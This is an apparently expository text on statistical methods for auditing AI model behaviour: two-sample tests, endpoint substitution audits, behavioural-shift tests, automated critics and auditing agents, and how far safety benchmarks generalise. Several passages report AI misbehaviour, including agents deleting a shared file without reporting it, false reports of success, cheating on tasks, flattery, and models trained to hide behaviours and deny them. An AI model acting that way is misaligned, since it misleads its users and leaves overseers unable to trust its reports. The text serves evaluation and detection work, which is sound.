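
A simple kernel is 1 if a judge gives two replies the same grade and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the reference's replies and 30% of the new AI model's. Two replies from the reference get the same grade with probability 0.82, two from the new AI model with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. With this kernel, the MMD is always twice the square of the difference between the two flag rates.

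Chance alone will produce some difference between two samples. To find out how much, the evaluator pools the replies, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. If the sources have the same distribution, the true division into groups is no different from a random one. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B).

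If the judge flags one of ten replies from one source and three of ten from the other, the p-value is about 0.58. If it flags 10 of 100 and 30 of 100, the p-value is below 0.001. This permutation test needs no formula for the reference distribution, because shuffling the replies between the sources generates it.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can detect any difference given enough samples, but long replies rarely repeat, so a small sample may contain no matches. A kernel based on whether an answer is correct detects only changes that affect correctness. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It cannot detect every difference, but it needs far fewer samples to detect the common ones. This trade-off is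 to be expected from Janssen's limit on power.

### Training a classifier to separate the samples

Instead of choosing a kernel, an evaluator can train a classifier on half of the replies to predict which source each came from, then measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sources have the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%. If the classifier got 120 of 200 right, the p-value would be about 0.003. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) notes that two-sample tests suit systems that are easy to sample but whose likelihood nobody can calculate. OpenAI has compared real and simulated conversations in a similar way.

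The classifier also partly makes up for the missing probability distribution. According to *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), its odds, multiplied by a known constant, give the likelihood ratio between the two sources. The constant is 1 when the samples are equal in size. In that case, if a well-calibrated classifier gives a reply an 80% chance of coming from the new AI model, the reply is four times as probable from the new model as from the reference. The evaluator can then read the replies with the highest ratios to find out what has changed.

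A classifier may need many replies. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method is unsuitable for small samples because it splits the data, and that accuracy is a coarse measure with low power. The classifier can also succeed for trivial reasons. If the new version uses more bullet points, formatting alone might make accuracy almost perfect, while a rare but serious change in honesty would barely raise it.

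### Is this the same AI model?

Gao and colleagues developed their test to check whether companies that sell access to an AI model are serving the one they advertise. A provider can cut costs by storing the model's weights less precisely, for example, which changes its replies slightly. In the main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage and drew an average of ten replies to each. The test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, but it was much weaker against the smallest reduction in precision. It also detected more than half of the models that had received a little extra training on computer code, although none of the prompts involved code.

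The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach an AI model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted two levels of precision as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from the original model's at both levels. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

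A large distance did not always mean worse performance. For a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In one pair, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but their MMD was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

More recent tests are much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied for most probable first word of the reply. With randomness set to its minimum, tiny changes in the AI model's weights can break the tie, so a few short answers are enough to detect them. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced one AI model with another. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. But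 the prompts can be as short as a single token, so the answers show only that something has changed, not how the AI model now treats its users.

Such sensitivity is a disadvantage when honest providers can choose different settings, such as the level of randomness, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by scoring how surprising each reply would be from the advertised AI model, adjusting for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counting the replies that remain very surprising. It sets the threshold for this count high enough to keep false alarms at about 5% or less under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

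On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings where a cheaper AI model answered a tenth of the requests. When the researchers calibrated an MMD test and a rank-based test to the same range of honest configurations, neither detected the main substitutes on short replies. But with typical user settings, API-TAIL detected an older release from the developer's own platform in only 7% of audits, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

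Alignment evaluators face a worse version of this difficulty because many different ways of behaving are acceptable. Each additional kind of behaviour the test allows makes false alarms less likely but real faults harder to detect. Researchers can list the providers' legitimate settings, then run and measure each one, but nobody has a complete list of acceptable conduct.

### Comparing behaviour instead of text

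An evaluator can ignore harmless changes in wording by comparing scores for a particular behaviour. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give the same prompts to an approved AI model and its current version, and an automatic grader scores every reply. The evaluator sets a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the difference is within the tolerance. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair of scores multiplies it by

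(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the approved version's score, b′ is the current version's, and φ is a small neural network that the researchers train on earlier pairs to separate the two sets of scores. If the claim is true, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore look at the results after every batch and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. If each pair increased the wealth by 1%, this would take about 300 pairs.

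Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small AI models, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 replies. They also trained the original Llama-3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its replies became more toxic. One of the resulting versions was the most toxic of all those tested, ahead of the version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

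The test is two-sided, so it can also flag an improvement. In a second experiment, the researchers compared Llama-3's translations with those of a multilingual AI model that translated better, and the test detected a difference in nearly every trial after 100 samples. The method also needs a grader for the behaviour being tested, which Richter and colleagues say is still an open problem for deception. It is not designed to find faults that appear only after a rare trigger.

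If the test finds no change, that is weak evidence that the two versions behave similarly, as with any passed test. To claim that behaviour has stayed within a tolerance, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference. If the judge flags 50 of 1,000 replies from the old version and 55 of 1,000 from the new one, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. This supports the claim that the rate has risen by less than 3 points, but not that it has risen by less than 1.

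Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measure features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and compare each using a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Testing many features increases the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Fisher's method instead combines k independent p-values into −2 Σ ln p, which follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For example, p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10 are all above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017, but their combined p-value under Fisher's method is 0.016.

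Dima and colleagues also describe how an attacker could insert instructions that make an AI model's replies slightly more positive overall while each reply still looks normal. A judge that grades one transcript at a time would probably miss the change, which only a comparison of distributions is likely to reveal.

The reference can also be the same AI model under different conditions. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample replies to a prompt before and after a change and compare their meanings with a permutation test. They asked a medical question and told the model to answer in a particular role. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, made no significant difference to GPT-4's replies, while the roles of comedian and scientific reviewer did. Several smaller models' replies changed significantly in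 at least one medical role.

With this design, an evaluator can test a requirement without fully describing ideal conduct. For example, an AI model that does not flatter should give the same answer to a factual question whatever political views the user expresses. Answers that change with those views break the requirement, but consistent answers may still be false.

### Criticism in a latent space

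Comparing whole texts can hide an important pattern among thousands of unimportant ones. Criticism in a latent space compares hidden features that a statistical model infers from the data. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (Seth, Murray and Williams, 2017) sets out a general version. If a statistical model is right, the hidden values inferred from the data should look like draws from its prior. An evaluator might assume that failure rates in the earlier 20 scenarios form a single hump around 20%, but the inferred rates would fall into a low group of 16 and a high group of four. Comparing these rates with the prior reveals the fault without simulated data sets or a specially chosen discrepancy.

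Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, adapted the idea to language models, which have no hidden variables that an outsider can easily interpret. They used a separate and much simpler statistical model, the critic, to extract the feature of interest. In one experiment the feature was the order of sections in an article. A classifier labelled each section by type, such as "background" or "reception", and the critic gave the probability of each type following the previous one. For a sequence z of M section types, they calculated

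latent perplexity = exp(−E[log P(z)] / M),

where P is the critic's probability and E is an average over articles. The result is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next section as hard to predict. Ordinary perplexity is the same measure for the next token.

The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on medical articles, with and without section titles, and had the models write new articles. People then judged whether the order of the sections made sense.

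| Source of articles | Token perplexity | Latent perplexity | Share judged to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, trained without titles | 11.09 | 7.92 | 50% |
| GPT-Neo, trained with titles | 10.96 | 4.17 | 66% |
| GPT-2, trained without titles | 11.50 | 3.76 | 71% |
| GPT-2, trained with titles | 11.38 | 2.68 | 88% |
| Real articles | | 2.58 | 87% |

GPT-Neo predicted individual tokens slightly better but organised its articles worse. Latent perplexity ranked the sources almost exactly as people did. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted tokens better but were no better at ordering sections. The largest had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this finding is weak evidence about current AI models, but the method does not depend on model size. Deng and colleagues found no comparable fault in how the AI models combined topics, which shows that the result depends on what the critic extracts.

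For an alignment evaluation, the hidden sequence could be the steps of a programming task. Suppose that after a failed test, careful human programmers report success 0.5% of the time and an AI model reports it 5% of the time. A critic fitted to the human records would reveal the difference even if every report was fluent and plausible. It would also penalise the model for asking for help much more often than people do, even though asking more often might be an improvement. A low latent perplexity is not always good either. On Wikipedia articles, text from one version of GPT-2 scored 4.67 and the real articles scored 4.80, because text that sticks to the most common patterns can look more typical than real text.

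### The generative predictive p-value

Posterior predictive checks are another option, but they normally require drawing parameters from a posterior, which an evaluator can't do with a language model. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) shows how to run the checks without those draws. It studies in-context learning, in which a user puts worked examples in the prompt and the AI model continues the pattern. On one interpretation, the AI model behaves as if it had inferred a hidden explanation of the examples, and its predictions average over the explanations that remain plausible.

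The method works because a parameter can be recovered from a long enough series of the data it produces. With a flat prior, the evaluator who saw three failures in ten runs calculates a probability of 4/12, or one third, that the next run fails. Instead of drawing θ from the posterior, the evaluator can simulate that run, add the result to the data, recalculate the probability and continue. After thousands of simulated runs, the share of failures settles at some value. Repeating the whole process gives a different value each time, and these values follow the posterior for θ.

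This works because the predictions form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the current value. If the next run fails, the probability of failure rises to 5/13, and if it succeeds, the probability falls to 4/13. Weighted by their chances, these average one third, which is the current probability. Simulated data therefore add no information on average.

To calculate the generative predictive p-value, the researchers replace the calculated probabilities with the AI model's own predictions:

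1. Start with the examples in the prompt and have the AI model generate more of them, each time adding the new one to the prompt.
2. Use the extended prompt to generate a replicated data set.
3. Calculate how surprising the AI model finds the replicated data and a set of real examples kept out of the prompt, using the average negative log probability per token.
4. Repeat, and count how often the replicated data are at least as surprising as the real ones.

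A low value means that the AI model finds the real examples less probable than its own imitations, so it has probably not learned the task. Jesson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this value equals the posterior predictive p-value when the simulated data sets are infinitely long. They tested the method on Llama-2 7B with two tasks that it could do and two at which it was little better than guessing. At every threshold they tried, the p-value distinguished the two kinds of task more often than chance, which is encouraging but modest evidence from four tasks.

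Later work has cast doubt on the martingale assumption. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. Jesson and colleagues generated only ten extra examples in their language tasks, so similar drift could affect much of each series. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) adds that the order of the examples can change the predictions, which could not happen if the AI model were computing an exact posterior predictive distribution.

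The check may still be useful, since prediction rules without the martingale property can produce a valid posterior if their predictions converge (*TabMGP*, 2025). But an evaluator can't rely on the theorem to interpret the p-value and should calibrate it on tasks with known answers.

The method also needs log probabilities, and it measures capability rather than alignment. An evaluator could fill the prompt with honest progress reports and check whether the AI model assigns unusually low probability to other honest reports. A pass would show that the model can predict what an honest worker would write. A model that deceives skilfully could also pass, because it needs the same knowledge to write a convincing false report.

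### Faults in the reference

A test can be very sensitive to changes in text but rarely detect changes in conduct. With 250 replies from each source, the test by Gao and colleagues usually detected alterations such as lower numerical precision. But if the misbehaviour rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, an ordinary comparison of the judge's flags on 250 replies from each version would detect the increase less than 5% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need more than 1,000 replies from each version.

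Larger samples don't help when the reference has the same fault as the AI model being tested. If the approved version flatters users in 20% of conversations, a new version that does the same will pass, and one that does so in only 2% will probably fail. Rauba and colleagues, for example, measure "alignment" as similarity to GPT-4. They found a significant difference for only two of the AI models they compared, but finding none for the others is evidence of good conduct only if GPT-4's replies were good.

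Human text is a broader reference, but it contains flattery, evasion and lies, and people may not have faced the situations an AI model works in. An AI model that admitted every mistake would differ from most human workers. An evaluator could use only exemplary human work, but choosing it would require the same judgement of good conduct that the comparison was supposed to replace.

A written specification can prohibit behaviour that is common among people and AI models. But it usually gives no frequencies, so the evaluator has to choose a judge to flag violations of each rule and set a limit on how many are allowed. For "Never deceive the user", the evaluator might require that the judge flag none of 3,000 replies. By the rule of three, a model that passes has a flagged rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Another evaluator could reasonably require 30,000 replies, or count misleading omissions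 as deception when the first did not. The same model could then pass one test and fail the other, even though both tests follow the same rule.

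## How should evaluators choose which faults to look for?

Any check on an AI model's behaviour can reveal some faults and not others. In the earlier example of 20 scenarios, the total number of failures revealed no problem, but the variance between scenarios, calculated from the same 200 runs, showed that the measurement model was badly wrong. An evaluation suite is in effect a list of discrepancy measures, and a clean result applies only to the faults those measures can reveal.

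### Lists and searches

Most evaluation suites start from known risks, such as flattery, sabotage and false reports of success. Janssen's limit on statistical power supports using such a list, because a test that looks for every fault is poor at detecting any one of them. Evaluators can also rerun the same tests on every new version of a model and compare the results. Box's advice to worry about tigers before mice is a reason to include the most harmful faults even if they seem unlikely.

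The overall rate of a fault can still be low when the fault is very common in a small group of users. Suppose an AI model flatters 2% of users in general but always flatters the employees of one company. If those employees appear in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, the overall rate rises only to about 3%. An evaluator who calculated the rate separately for each employer would find a rate of 100% for that company, but would first have to think of dividing users that way.

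The alternative is an open-ended search, in which a person or an AI model looks through the results for anything odd and decides afterwards what to measure. This can find faults that nobody listed, but also patterns that are only noise. Researchers faced this problem when they began to automate statistical model criticism.

### An automated critic

In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) used a four-step system, with a language model to choose the discrepancies and a significance test to judge them.

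1. A language model reads a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, but not the data. It proposes test statistics and writes each one as a short Python function.
2. The system uses each function as the discrepancy in a posterior predictive check and calculates its p-value.
3. The system applies a Bonferroni correction and discards every discrepancy that is not significant.
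4. The language model describes each remaining discrepancy in plain words, for a person or another language model to use in revising the statistical model.

The filtering matters because language models can produce criticisms that sound expert but are false. Li and colleagues showed this with simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The radon level depended on uranium and on the floor where it was measured. The statistical model left out the floor, and the data included two irrelevant variables, county and soil. Revisions guided by an ordinary language-model critic often added every available variable. CriticAL proposed 20 criticisms, and five passed the test. Four correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. The fifth was correct that the statistical model got the range of radon levels wrong, but it gave no cause, and the language model making the revision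 then added variables indiscriminately.

CriticAL guards against invented criticisms mainly by requiring each one to correspond to a number that anyone can recompute. The language model also can't design a statistic around an accidental pattern, because it doesn't see the data. For the same reason, it can miss obvious faults. For one real data set, it gave no good criticism of a statistical model that predicted negative values for a quantity that was never negative. The written explanations are also less protected than the numbers, since a significant discrepancy doesn't prove that the language model has named the right cause.

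In a larger simulation, Li and colleagues tested correct and deliberately wrong statistical models, with 24 test statistics for each data set. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At any false-alarm rate, CriticAL detected more faults than checks of the mean and variance did. A normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed data can match the mean and variance, so those checks can miss the heavy tails. CriticAL proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

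The researchers also had a language model use the criticisms to revise statistical models that experts had written for real data. The revised models predicted better than the originals by more than two standard errors on 82% of the data sets. Some of this improvement probably came from the language model's general knowledge of statistics. The researchers also tested revisions by a critic that had only the original code and no test results. CriticAL's revisions predicted better than these by more than two standard errors on 53% of the data sets and worse by that margin on 29%.

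Later systems have automated more of Box's loop. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapted CriticAL's critic for a system that writes theories of human judgement and tests them on people online. The system's theories predicted behaviour better than leading published ones in three areas of psychology. In one area, the researchers ran a follow-up study with 1,108 people and fixed the analysis beforehand. Two of the three new theories significantly outperformed the best of the system's starting theories.

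This success doesn't show how much the critic contributed. In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) got good statistical models from an AI agent that had no separate critic, only a score on held-out data and the fitting algorithm's warnings. On one simulated data set, the agent's model scored slightly better than the true model, probably because the agent had used the same test data repeatedly. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that adding a language-model critic to an automated search can make the results worse, especially when the critic's errors push the search in a consistent direction. It recommends comparing any search that uses such a critic with the same search run without one.

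### A hundred checks

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent checks on an AI model that has none of the faults in question, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average there will be five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 100 checks uses a threshold of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the checks are independent, but it greatly reduces power. A check that would detect a certain fault 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about 25% of the time at the corrected level.

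A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate. This is the average share of reported faults that are false alarms, counted as zero when there is nothing to report. The evaluator chooses an acceptable rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m.

The evaluator then reports the faults with the k smallest p-values. Suppose ten of the 100 p-values are below 0.05: 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0015, 0.0021, 0.009, 0.017, 0.026, 0.034 and 0.045. With q = 0.05, the limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and so on. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.0025, but the sixth is above its limit of 0.003 and all the later ones are above theirs, so the evaluator reports five faults. The evaluator would report two with the Bonferroni correction and all ten with no correction. The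 Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent checks and for some kinds of correlated ones.

An evaluator who would block a release over a single alarm needs the stricter Bonferroni guarantee. When choosing which transcripts to read next, a few false leads do little harm, so a false discovery rate as high as 20% might be acceptable.

Both corrections require the number of checks, which nobody knows in an open-ended search. Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts and notices that the AI model is curt with users who make spelling mistakes has also considered many other patterns without counting them. Evaluators can solve this problem by searching one sample for hypotheses and testing them on another. If the search produces ten hypotheses, the Bonferroni threshold for the second sample is 0.005, however many patterns the searcher considered in the first. When the list of hypotheses is fixed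 in advance, splitting the data usually loses power compared with a corrected test on all of it.

### Searching for changes in behaviour

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues applied this practice to AI models before and after a modification. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies to related prompts and offers a hypothesis describing a difference between the two versions. A second language model receives this description along with replies to new prompts. It isn't told which version wrote each reply, and it scores how well each one fits the description of either version. The researchers accept the hypothesis if the scores separate the two versions after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%. They keep all replies to the same prompt in the same sample, for the same reason that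 an evaluator should keep the runs of one scenario together.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave an AI model hidden instructions to adopt 36 personas, one at a time. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona. They then examined real modifications. For a model trained on another model's written reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 hypotheses about its values and personality passed. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, none of the 135 passed. The forgetting did have side effects, which appeared with prompts about factual subjects. About 10 of 50 hypotheses passed there, and the altered model gave vaguer answers and made more mistakes.

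*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a similar way. It found that the share of replies containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. The difference is real but hardly dangerous. Open-ended searches will find many like it, so someone still has to decide which of them matter.

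*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches the probabilities that language models assign to existing text, instead of their replies. It finds groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicts much better than another. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had nearly equal average perplexities on the test text, 9.86 and 9.80. Differences in how well such closely matched models predict particular kinds of formatting and grammar appeared only in these small groups.

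All of these tools need a second AI model for comparison. An auditing agent instead questions a single AI model, follows up on suspicious answers and reports the faults it suspects. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 AI models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many different openings for a text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format.

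Giving the agent summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions at the time focused on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. A targeted list can therefore narrow a later search. An auditor could avoid this by exploring independently before reading the results of the standard tests.

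The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the faulty AI models. For models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and might do better with a more capable model.

### Checks that duplicate each other

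A long list of checks may cover fewer faults than it appears to if some of them are redundant. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2021) introduces a way to detect similar redundancy among statistical models. The method simulates data from one fitted model and tests whether those data would pass the predictive check for another.

In the main example, the data form three clusters, and the analyst fits four statistical models, with one to four clusters. All four pass their own predictive checks, even the one with a single cluster, because too few clusters can still cover the data if they are wide enough. Data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models fail the check for the three-cluster model, so the third cluster captures something real. Data simulated from the three-cluster model pass the check for the four-cluster model, so the fourth cluster adds nothing that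 this check can detect.

The analyst can also run the comparison in both directions. If each statistical model's data pass the other's check, the two are interchangeable for that purpose, and the analyst can keep the simpler one. If model A's data pass model B's check but B's data fail A's, Moran and colleagues recommend A. If each model's data fail the other's check, each captures something the other misses, so both are worth keeping.

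An evaluator could compare two alignment evaluations in a similar way by running both on a collection of AI models with known faults. If the same models pass both, the second evaluation adds little for those faults, even if its questions look different. In the results from Sheshadri and colleagues, two agents were better at finding different faults. The agent with Petri's summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent without them. For an AI model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent with the summaries succeeded in 37 runs and the agent without them in 60. Each approach often found a fault that the other missed, so evaluators have good reason to use both, even though one has a higher overall success rate.

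Redundant checks also make corrections for multiple testing too strict. If 100 checks consist of ten groups of ten near-identical checks, the Bonferroni threshold is about ten times stricter than necessary. The evaluator would then have a 25% chance of detecting the fault in the earlier example, compared with about 50% if the duplicates had been removed.

### Faults that nobody has thought of

A list contains only faults that its writers thought of. An automated critic may have similar limits, because its language model proposes ideas to which it assigns high probability. Prystawski and colleagues warn that scientists who rely on the same AI agents for theories may overlook good alternatives to which those agents assign low probability. Sheshadri and colleagues observed a related failure when one of their AI models became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries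 gave the auditing agents direct descriptions of this behavior, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

However, a search can find a fault that nobody imagined beforehand. Pope and colleagues examined an AI model after researchers had edited ten facts in its weights, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard set of yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no change. The open-ended comparison showed that the edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and that it was more willing to justify harm. Evaluators working from a list of expected faults would probably not have included the first of these.

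Box also argued for examining residuals because a general check can reveal that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. When the best available statistical model predicts new results badly, the system prompts a language model for alternatives. It can therefore detect a fault before anyone has thought of the right alternative, but it needs that alternative to repair the model.

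The objection is much stronger when a fault never affects the results. Kempf and colleagues tested their two methods on an AI model trained to assume its users were female. Neither method detected the assumption, because it never appeared in the model's replies to their 1,000 prompts. No discrepancy calculated from those replies could have revealed it, so an evaluator would need different prompts or access to the model's internal workings.

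*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one use of such access. Briefly training a small number of an AI model's parameters on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger and the examples don't closely resemble the behaviour. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings and doesn't include a full comparison with other auditing methods.

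Evaluators can estimate how much a search misses by having one team plant faults and another look for them. The 35.5% and 58.0% success rates are estimates of this kind. They apply to faults that the first team thought of and knew how to create, so the rate for faults that arise unexpectedly in ordinary training could be quite different.

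## Which situations does a safety evaluation speak for?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when Anthropic calls an AI model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Customers and regulators usually want to know how the model will behave in the situations it encounters after release. An evaluation's reference population is the set of situations that its users want the result to describe, and how often each occurs.

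Alignment evaluations rarely define the set of situations they are meant to represent. Williams and colleagues note that developers' pre-release tests mostly combine artificial prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts chosen because they are difficult or dangerous. Such a test can show that an AI model sometimes commits a fault, but the failure rate depends on which prompts the testers wrote or chose as well as on the AI model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

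### What a repeat would keep

A misbehaviour rate, like a predictive check, depends on what would stay fixed if the study were repeated. Besides the prior and posterior versions of the check, Gelman and colleagues describe a mixed replication for hierarchical models, which draws new parameters from the same distribution as the original ones.

For the earlier evaluation with 20 scenarios, each kind of repeat gives a different forecast.

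| What the repeat redraws | What it keeps | Failures to expect in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The runs | The 20 scenarios | Close to 40 |
| The runs and the scenarios | The way of producing scenarios | Usually 20 to 60 |
| The runs, the scenarios and the way of producing them | Only the AI model | No basis for a forecast |

The second row is a mixed replication. The third row covers a customer who applies a reported misbehaviour rate to its own work, because the customer's tasks come from a different source.

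### Twenty-five written scenarios

On 1 December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks compares 20 AI models by how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

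OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

The average gives each of the 25 scenarios a weight of 4%, so the score describes use split evenly among them. No customer has that mix of work. A score of 4.1% could mean that an AI model cheats about 4% of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one and hardly ever in the others. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see very different results in the two cases. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the average, which helps a customer tell which case applies.

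The largest differences in the ranking would remain under almost any weighting of the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that it cheated in at most about 20% of runs in any one of them. It would look worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash only to a customer whose work consisted almost entirely of situations in which Astra sometimes cheats and Flash hardly ever does. A change of weights could much more easily reverse the order of the models that averaged 4.1% and 8.0%.

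Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. An interval can account for chance variation between runs and, if the analyst treats the scenarios as a sample, for chance in which scenarios the writers produced. The results contain no information about a customer's tasks, so an interval computed from them cannot account for how those tasks differ from the writers' scenarios.

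In press coverage of the tracker, the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the finding to higher-stakes settings. Faisal cites some evidence for a connection from Anthropic research, in which AI models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. This evidence makes a high cheating score a reasonable warning sign, but it isn't enough to convert the 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios into a rate for high-stakes work.

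### Sampling frames and exchangeability

Survey statisticians usually start from a sampling frame, a list of everything the survey could include. They draw from it at random, with known probabilities, so the sample describes the whole list within a margin of error they can calculate. The sample doesn't describe anything missing from the list. For an AI model already in use, the provider's log of conversations can serve as the frame. Scenarios written for an evaluation have no frame, because nobody can list all the scenarios the writers might have produced or say how probable each one was.

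Even a very large collection can lack a sampling frame. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of these reports as severe, but people are probably more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly misleading summary, and they can't report a deception they never noticed. The collection also has no count of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give a misbehaviour rate, though it could suggest faults for evaluators to test for.

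Without a sampling frame, an evaluator can still generalise by assuming that results from the tested and untested situations are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels on the situations would not change how probable the evaluator considers any set of results. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable series of successes and failures behaves as if the outcomes were independent, each with the same unknown probability of success. An evaluator who accepts the assumption can therefore estimate that probability from the tested situations and apply the estimate to an untested one.

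The assumption is a judgement about what the evaluator knows, and it is often implausible for specially written tests. To test for cheating, writers have to create situations where an AI model can cheat and a grader can detect it. Many real tasks offer no chance to cheat, so the test may overstate how often the model cheats in ordinary work. Real tasks may also contain temptations the writers never imagined, in which case the test would understate it. Applying METR's time horizons to software work in general requires the same assumption.

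### Many rates for one conversation

Exchangeability is more plausible within a narrow group, such as coding tasks in which a program keeps failing its tests. But any conversation belongs to many groups, and each can have a different misbehaviour rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

Suppose an AI model files 40 false reports in 1,000 coding runs, a rate of 4%. Thirty of them come from the 50 runs in which the program kept failing its tests, so the rate is 60% in those runs and about 1% in the other 950. A user whose program is failing should expect a rate closer to 60% than to 4%. If the user also works in an unusual programming language, only two of the 50 runs might use that language, too few to estimate a rate.

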